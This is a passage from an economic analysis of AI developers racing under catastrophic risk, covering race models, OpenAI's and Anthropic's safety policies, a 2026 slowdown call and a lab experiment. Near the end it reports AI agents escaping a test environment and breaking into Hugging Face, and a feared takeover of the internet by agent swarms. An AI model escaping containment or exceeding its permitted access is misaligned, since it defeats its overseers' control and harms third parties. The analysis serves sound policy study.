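| 1 | 3 | 8.25% |
| 2 | 3 | 5.75% |
| 2 | 6 | 8.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75% |

Developers hurry more when the prize is larger relative to the stake they already hold. Only this ratio matters, as the second and fourth rows show. (Li Gan assumes that B is positive, so the first row shows the limit as B approaches zero.) In the banking model by Hellmann and colleagues, a larger franchise made a bank more careful because the extra profit from a year's gamble stayed the same. Here, a boom that doubled both every developer's present profits and the prize would leave them as impatient as before.

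The last row shows how much stakes could help even without a prize. Each developer still counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so to accept a month's delay it requires three times the safety gain that the group would. The group, in turn, counts only the developers' own losses, not the external loss to everyone else.

In the main example, half of each developer's expected value comes from the prize and half from its present stake. For Anthropic, that would mean a stake of about $875 billion at the higher valuation. If the stake is instead the $200 billion that its current profits would support, and its rivals are similar, the threshold rises to about 14 per cent with the same κ.

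### Simulated risks

Li Gan takes the baseline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, developers that spend half their compute on capability research get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The next table gives the results for three developers.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
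|---|---|---|---|
| Race for a prize nine times the stake | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Race for a prize three times the stake | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race for a prize equal to the stake | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Separate decisions, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Joint decision, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Joint decision, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

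The last row is hard to imagine, since the developers would almost stop improving their models for nearly six years. A year's delay is more plausible but would still leave the chance of catastrophe close to one half. Restraint by a single developer would reduce the risk less. If one developer cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent.

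Ending the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and an unlimited joint decision. That figure exaggerates the importance of the prize, because the two causes of racing multiply each other. If each developer first had to account for all the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 per cent, and ending the contest would then close the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, ending the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

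The results depend heavily on the starting level of risk. Li Gan also tries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, with κ adjusted so that developers still spend half their compute on capability research. Developers then refuse a month's delay unless V is at least 1.7 per cent. A joint decision would cut the risk to 3.8 per cent, and the contest explains on average 44 per cent of the gap. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to explain the race without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although the survey questions are not about a takeoff as fast as this one.

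The model is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Nobody has observed developers in a takeoff period, so Li Gan assumes that they would spend half their compute on capability research and that the prize is half of the industry's value, then chooses κ to fit. A larger prize with a smaller κ would fit equally well. If the prize were 88 per cent of the value, as the estimate from Anthropic's profits suggests, refitting would reduce κ to about 0.042 and bring the threshold back to 8.25 per cent.

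Delay helps in the model only because developers learn more about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and developers would not choose one even if they decided jointly.

Li Gan also fixes safety research at 5 per cent of compute, so the model cannot show whether a developer with more to lose would spend more on it. If a 25 per cent share is imposed instead, racing developers put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Li Gan therefore expects the safety audits in the White House accord to do little to slow the race.

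### Is there a prize to win?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that being first is worth much. They write mainly about the United States and China, but most of their argument applies to companies as well. A race has a finish line, and competition in AI has none. A leader's knowledge also leaks to its rivals:

- Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small company, used it to overtake Google.

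- OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own.

- Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

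Arbel and Tokson also see few network effects in AI, meaning that a model does not become much more useful to each customer as more people use it. Customers can therefore leave the leading developer as soon as a rival offers something better or cheaper.

The prize would be much smaller if leads were short. If the leader earns an extra $1 billion a month, a permanent lead is worth $400 billion at Li Gan's discount rate, but a lead that rivals close after four months is worth about $4 billion. With three developers whose stakes are $133 billion each, the threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.25 to about 0.9 per cent. Li Gan's model also has a stronger version of this result. If every developer published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and each one's research would move the whole industry, so they would slow down as much as under a joint decision. Real leaks are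 slower and less complete, and they reach foreign rivals that the model leaves out.

Easy copying makes a lead less valuable, but it also threatens a developer's current profits. If customers switch readily, those profits are no more secure than the lead the developer hopes to gain. When both shrink in the same proportion, the incentive to race stays the same. If the race has no finish line, developers may also have to compete for a new short lead every few months, so a slow developer could lose more than the value of a single lead.

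The strongest argument that the prize is large is that AI may speed up AI research. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would give a lasting lead only if the returns were exponential, whereas most technologies have diminishing returns, and AI would run into shortages of chips and electricity. Even a short lead could matter in Li Gan's baseline, where half the progress of an 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months. A developer three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. It would catch up three months later, unless the leader had used that time to take its customers or stop it from competing.

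Developers respond to the prize they expect, which may be much larger than the real one. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, as each side speeds up because it sees the other doing so. High share prices may have a similar effect, because a developer whose investors have already paid for future leadership may find it hard to tell them that it will settle for its current profits.

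## The number of AI developers and the decision to slow down

In Li Gan's model, the threshold for accepting a month's delay rises with the number of developers. With the stake and prize of the main example, it is 5 per cent for two developers and 8.25 per cent for three. This suggests that mergers would make the remaining developers more careful. Other recent models partly support this, but the result depends on what developers choose and where the danger comes from.

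### Speed and safety from one budget

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a disaster but delays it. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

To see why, suppose a firm's chance of winning a contest is its share of the industry's total speed. Raising its own speed by 1 per cent then improves its chance by 0.5 per cent against one equal rival, but by 0.9 per cent against nine. Suppose also that losers get nothing, and that the chance of avoiding a disaster equals the share of its resources that the winner spends on safety rather than speed. Each firm would then put 33 per cent of its resources into speed if there were two firms, and 47 per cent if there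 were ten.

Firms may race to build AGI even when they would all prefer that nobody built it. In the next table, each firm has a present stake of 600, the prize is 100, and AGI has a 20 per cent chance of destroying everything.

| Outcome | Expected value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 600 |
| The firm builds it first | 560 |
| A rival builds it first | 480 |

A firm without rivals would not build AGI, because it would lose 40 on average. But if a rival is racing, winning is worth 80 more than losing. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. The bank in Hellmann and colleagues' model could keep its franchise by being prudent, but a careful AI developer can still lose everything if a rival is careless.

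A larger stake does not end this race. If each firm had 6,000 to lose, winning would still be worth 80 more than losing, because a disaster destroys the stake in either case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a catastrophe that would hit every player equally does not deter any of them from racing to deploy AGI, however large it is. A larger stake does give a firm more reason to make its own AGI safe in case it wins.

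In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race for an AGI with negative expected value once there are more than a critical number of them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk if there are more. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk of disaster in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

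An additional developer can also make the race safer if it is cautious enough. Suppose a government project whose AGI has only a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster joins the race in the table. A firm that lost to it would expect 570, which is more than the 560 from winning with a riskier AGI, so the firm would no longer want to win by neglecting safety. A private firm could have a similar effect if it committed to a slower and safer approach and its rivals believed it. Bueno de Mesquita sees this as one reason AI companies might support regulation while investing billions in the race, since common rules would reduce the pressure on each company.

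### How far rivals go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop a technology at a constant speed and choose when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger comes from developing the technology beyond what anyone has built, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

A firm should stop development when the proportional gain in profit from continuing falls below the hazard, or rate of disasters. If another month would permanently raise its profits by 3 per cent, it should continue if the risk of ending them is 2 per cent, but stop if the risk is 4 per cent. As in Li Gan's model, doubling all profits would not change the decision.

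High profits can still make a firm stop earlier if further development would add proportionally less to them. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, development cuts the cost of a product that both firms sell. If the most that any customer would pay is five times the initial cost, the firms stop after cutting the cost by at most 44 per cent. If it is seven times the initial cost, the paper's formula gives at most 22 per cent, because a further saving adds proportionally less to a wide margin. This is close to the franchise-value hypothesis, but the firms stop earlier because they have less to gain rather than more to lose.

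Rivalry usually makes developers go further, since a firm that pulls ahead also takes customers from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rivals never stop before the point where a monopolist (a firm whose rival stays at its starting technology) would stop. They also find that the rivals go no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stop immediately. A firm that stops there knows that the other will see this and stop too. This argument also works with more than two firms.

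In another of their examples, firms compete for shares of a market that grows as the technology improves. The next table applies their formulas to one set of their numbers and extends the formulas to ten firms and to a firm with no rivals.

| Firms | Chance of disaster before development stops |
|---|---|
| One firm with the whole market | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never advances | 44% |
| Two active rivals | up to 78% |
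| Ten active rivals | up to 92% |

The percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration. Going from one firm to two matters more here than going from two to ten, because a firm with one equal rival can gain a lot by getting ahead. If market shares did not depend on technology, the limit would be 22 per cent however many firms there were.

The conclusion about risk changes if the danger continues after development stops. The firm then faces the existing risk whether or not it stops, so only the added risk discourages it from continuing. Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, and one more step would raise profits by 1.5 per cent and the yearly risk of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If the yearly risk is already 5 per cent, the step reduces the value of future profits by about 2 per cent (0.2 ÷ (5 + 5)), which outweighs the gain, so the firm stops. If the risk is already 15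 per cent, the reduction is only about 1 per cent, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The firm is like a bank with a small franchise, except that danger, rather than competition, makes the franchise small.

### Slowing down only if the other does

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, models two firms that can each change speed, pause or restart at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

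Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Compared with pacing, racing alone then adds 10 percentage points to a firm's yearly profit growth, while racing together adds 5 points for each firm. If the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities:

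| Yearly risk while ahead of safety research | What the firms do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race | Both prefer racing together to pacing together |
| 5% to 10% | Race or pace | Both prefer pacing together, but neither wants to slow down alone |
| Above 10% | Pace | Each gains by slowing down for a while, even if the other races |

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." That answer fits the middle row, where an agreement could help both firms. In the first row, the firms have no use for an agreement, and a company that owned both would also prefer racing to pacing.

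Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If it advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the two limits in the table would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, because racing would add less to profits. Patience also helps if the risk grows as the leader gets further ahead, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

In the middle range, pacing also depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. Developers may keep their best models private for a time, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. With a discount rate of 12 per cent and a yearly risk of 6 per cent, the firms in the example can sustain pacing if new models stay hidden for no more than about three years. At a risk of 5.5 per cent, the limit is about a year and a half. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the time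 those models stay hidden. This version of the analysis assumes that an AI model causes no harm before release, so it leaves out accidents inside the company.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped can do more damage when stopping is permanent, as in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both firms would stop immediately if each could see whether the other had stopped. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn this (taking the model's unit of time as a year), they may instead race until disaster strikes, though few firms could hide a stop for that long.

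Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose news takes two years to arrive on average, and each firm suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. In the same example, both firms always race to disaster if each thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may stop together or race for ever. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, the probability that two rational firms race for ever is at most about 4 per cent. Firms need so little trust to stop because the risk in the example is so high that an endless race is worth little to anyone.

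Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help firms slow down. A firm loses less by stopping first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also loses less by racing until the other firm has stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops.

### Releasing a model too early or too late

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study the decision to release a product that may be unsafe. Each of two firms can release now or first spend one period on testing, which may miss the danger. Releasing the product shows whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later.

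Suppose each product has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product would cost its maker ten times one period's profit. Releasing now then loses 0.1 of that profit on average in the first period, or 0.05 each if both firms release and share the market. Suppose also that a test would find every unsafe product. The firms together would do best to wait, but they may not:

| Market share the first firm keeps | Expected gain from being first | What the firms do |
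|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Both wait or both release now |
| 70% | 0.17 | Both release now |

These figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between the safety of the two products. In the middle row, each firm releases only because it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". This kind of race is more likely when the products are more similar. A head start is valuable only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, which happens more often when the products are alike.

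Similar products can also have the opposite effect if tests are unreliable, because each firm can learn from the other's release. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 14 per cent chance that they are unsafe, and a test detects three-quarters of unsafe products. The first firm to release would keep 60 per cent of the market.

| Who releases now | Expected profit of a firm that releases | Expected profit of a firm that waits |
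|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.16 | – |
| One | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| Neither | – | 0.12 |

Both firms would earn more if both released than if both waited, but each prefers to let the other take the risk, so neither releases. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the firms' joint profit. If an unsafe product would do much more harm than its maker has to pay for, the delay may be good for everyone else.

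Competition can therefore make firms more cautious in this model, unlike in the models of development races. The difference comes from the assumption that firms can survive a rival's failure and learn from it. That is reasonable when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but not when a disaster ends the industry, because no firms would be left to apply the lesson.

### Would a monopolist be careful enough?

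In all of these models, firms may go faster or further than they would jointly choose when a lead brings a large reward, and they find it hard to slow down alone. Merging the firms would remove that pressure, but the merged firm would still choose the level of risk that is best for itself. None of the models shows that this level would be safe enough for society.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the harm from a disaster. In the earlier example of external loss, a monopolist is worth 40 and a disaster would do 1,000 of harm to others. If another month of development would raise the monopolist's profits by 3 per cent, it continues as long as the risk of disaster is below 3 per cent. If its customers gain as much from the technology as it does, the month is worth 2.4 to the firm and its customers together, while a disaster would cost society 1,080. Stopping would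 therefore be better for society once the risk exceeded about 0.2 per cent.

Choi and colleagues include harm to others, and they find that a monopolist releases its product at the right time only under a strict condition. The harm it does not pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, must equal its customers' benefit divided by its profit. If an unsafe product does harm of D, and customers gain C for every dollar of profit, the firm's liability has to be

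L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose customers gain three times the firm's profit and an unsafe product would do harm worth 100 times that profit. The right liability is then 25. With two equally important periods and a test that finds four-fifths of unsafe products, the monopolist decides as follows:

| Liability | Releases without testing if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1% |
| 25 | 4.8% (the best limit for society) |
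| 100 | 1.2% |

If customers gain three times a monopolist's profit, the monopolist receives only a quarter of the benefit. Full liability then makes it too cautious, because it bears all the harm. The right liability is a quarter of the harm, but for very large disasters, the more likely problem is that the monopolist cannot pay even that. It would need $250 billion for a disaster that did $1 trillion of harm. A monopolist might have more money than any of today's developers, but a developer with the $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand could pay the right liability for that disaster only if its customers gained at least 6.6 times as much as it did.

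## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Nobody has yet observed AI developers in the kind of race these models describe. But OpenAI, in April 2025, and Anthropic, in February 2026, put in writing how rivals' conduct affects their own safety rules.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability could make an existing danger much worse, for example by helping people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

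Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the risk that remained after safeguards as "medium" or lower. It could keep developing a model only if that rating was "high" or lower. The 2025 version added an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

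- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with an attack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, those 90 can use it instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent no attacks but still inconvenience honest customers. The argument is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second dangerous model adds its own risk. In that case the first condition should stop OpenAI from relaxing its rules.

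Critics objected to the clause (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. If a rival's safeguards stopped only 20 of the 100 criminals, the third condition would let OpenAI weaken its own until they stopped 21.

Adopting the clause did not lower any safeguard, and OpenAI changed other rules in the same revision for reasons unrelated to rivals. It stopped tracking the risk that models could manipulate people's opinions, because it thought this risk fell short of severe harm and needed a society-wide response. It made AI self-improvement a separate category with its own thresholds. It also planned to rely more on automated tests, with occasional deeper tests, because it was releasing models more often. OpenAI attributed the faster releases to technical advances, although competition may have given it a reason to use those advances quickly.

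### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer. The pause requirement applied to both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

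Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

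| Situation if Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause | Delay, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause | No commitment to delay |

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances. The first row resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Because OpenAI is so close, that row is unlikely to apply now, so Anthropic's obligations depend mainly on how it judges its rivals' safeguards.

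The policy gives a collective-action problem as the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described three other difficulties:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the actual risk unclear.
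- American politics had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and government action on AI safety had been slow.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. A RAND report judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Executives emphasized competition more when they spoke to the press. One told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

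Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises by AI companies are worthless. A promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to make one.

Anthropic argues that the old policy had achieved much of what it was meant to and that parts of it had become unrealistic. To comply, the company built better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, so competition also spread a safety practice. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. The new policy keeps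 the existing protections and adds public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

The new commitments explicitly depend on rivals, which is strong evidence that rivals influence what a developer is willing to promise. It is weaker evidence that they influence the developer's actual safeguards. A company may also find it easier to blame its rivals than its own commercial goals.

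### The call to pace the frontier

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation. He wanted frontier models to go through technical testing, as airliners do under the FAA. On 12 September he went further, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon also agreed, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

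Amodei was responding partly to OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Altman said he would commit to similar oversight.

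Anthropic's two positions in 2026 are consistent with each other. In the pacing model described earlier, there is a range of risk in which each firm would slow down if the other did, but not alone. However, an executive who supports a joint slowdown gives up nothing until one begins. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. New releases are a poor guide to the speed of research, so outsiders would need compute figures to know whether any company had slowed down.

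President Trump objected that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. The two sides may disagree less than these remarks suggest. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that most people who signed an open letter in favour of pacing still want rapid progress in medicine, science and ordinary AI products. They want to prevent a sudden, enormous acceleration, and most of their opponents do not mean that when they ask for AI to go fast.

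Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their rents. Compliance costs could have this effect. An audit costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. An agreement to slow down could also let the leaders spend less on research without losing customers to one another.

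But the effect on competition depends on the rule. A limit on how fast the most advanced models may improve would restrict the leaders first and give smaller developers time to catch up. Regulators could also exempt smaller companies from the most expensive requirements, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens.

If the critics are right about the rents, developers protected from competition would have more reason to avoid a disaster. But requiring a safeguard directly can be much cheaper than raising a firm's rents until it chooses to buy the safeguard, as in the earlier example of external loss.

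### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Li Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation and its relations with the government, but it would not be fined or shut down. The garages in New York faced stronger sanctions, but the state used them too rarely to stop cheating. Each signatory also has as much to gain from getting ahead as it did before the accord, so Li Gan's model predicts that the accord will have little effect on the race.

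The audits could still make pacing easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if the auditors examined unreleased AI models and told other developers what they found.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and their main analysis covers 338 people. The race worked as follows:

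1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Each player also earned points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.
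4. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players got 50 points each.
5. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the player's share of Unsafe choices times a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The next table compares the choices people made with what two players would expect to earn in a nine-round race.

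| Maximum risk | Average share of Unsafe choices | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

In the two riskier groups, both players would have done much better by always choosing Safe, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. The rules partly explain why. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player would win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds. Even at the highest maximum risk, that one choice would carry only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player would expect 99 points, compared with 59 from always choosing Safe.

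Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people were more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and found no difference. They added the 10 per cent risk group later. About 69 per cent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk, so its higher rate may partly reflect who took part. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

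The effect in the paper's title is also uncertain, because it comes from an unplanned analysis. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. A result that strong would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time in one version of the analysis and 11 per cent in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

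There is better evidence that players copied each other. A player who had chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But the odds rose by only about a third in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

A player who was sure to lose had no reason to choose Safe, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback and Unsafe always earned more points in the round. The owners of an insolvent thrift were in a similar position because they had nothing left to lose, but in an AI catastrophe the losers of the race would suffer too.

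An experiment played for small sums can show whether people respond to a rival in the direction a model predicts, but not how strongly a company with a board, regulators and a trillion-dollar valuation would respond. This experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every group competed under the same rules. Testing that would require some participants to develop the technology alone or face more rivals. To test franchise value, the experimenters could give players different sums before the race and take all of that money away after a setback.

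### Competition or something else?

Developers weakened or qualified some of their promises as competition grew, but over the same years models became more capable, American politics turned against regulation, and companies learned more about which dangers were real and which safeguards they could build. Each of these possible explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
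|---|---|
| Pressure from rivals | Less testing soon after a rival's release, mainly for models that compete with it |
| Safeguards that are too hard to build | Changes only to the most demanding requirements, even at a developer with a long lead |
| Weaker political support | Similar changes at many developers after a political shift, mainly in the country where it happened |
| Better knowledge of the risks | Looser rules where tests show little danger and stricter ones where they show more |

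Published policies are too few and change too rarely to distinguish these patterns. Anthropic's account of its 2026 revision includes at least three of the four explanations.

More useful data would come from inside the companies. For each model, researchers would need to know which tests the developer planned, which it ran, how much compute it used for them, and how much time passed between the end of training and release. They could then compare testing before and after a rival unexpectedly released a strong model. Suppose average testing time fell from 30 days to 20 for models that competed directly with the new one, and from 30 to 27 for the developer's other models. The extra seven-day fall would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of competition, if testing times for the two groups had been following similar trends.

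Even that would measure the pressure to keep up with a rival, not the effect of having less to lose. To isolate the effect of franchise value, researchers would need an event that changed the profits a developer already holds without changing the race. A large customer signing an unexpected ten-year contract might come close. No frontier AI developer has yet held a secure monopoly, so there is no record of how one would behave with large profits and no rival close behind.
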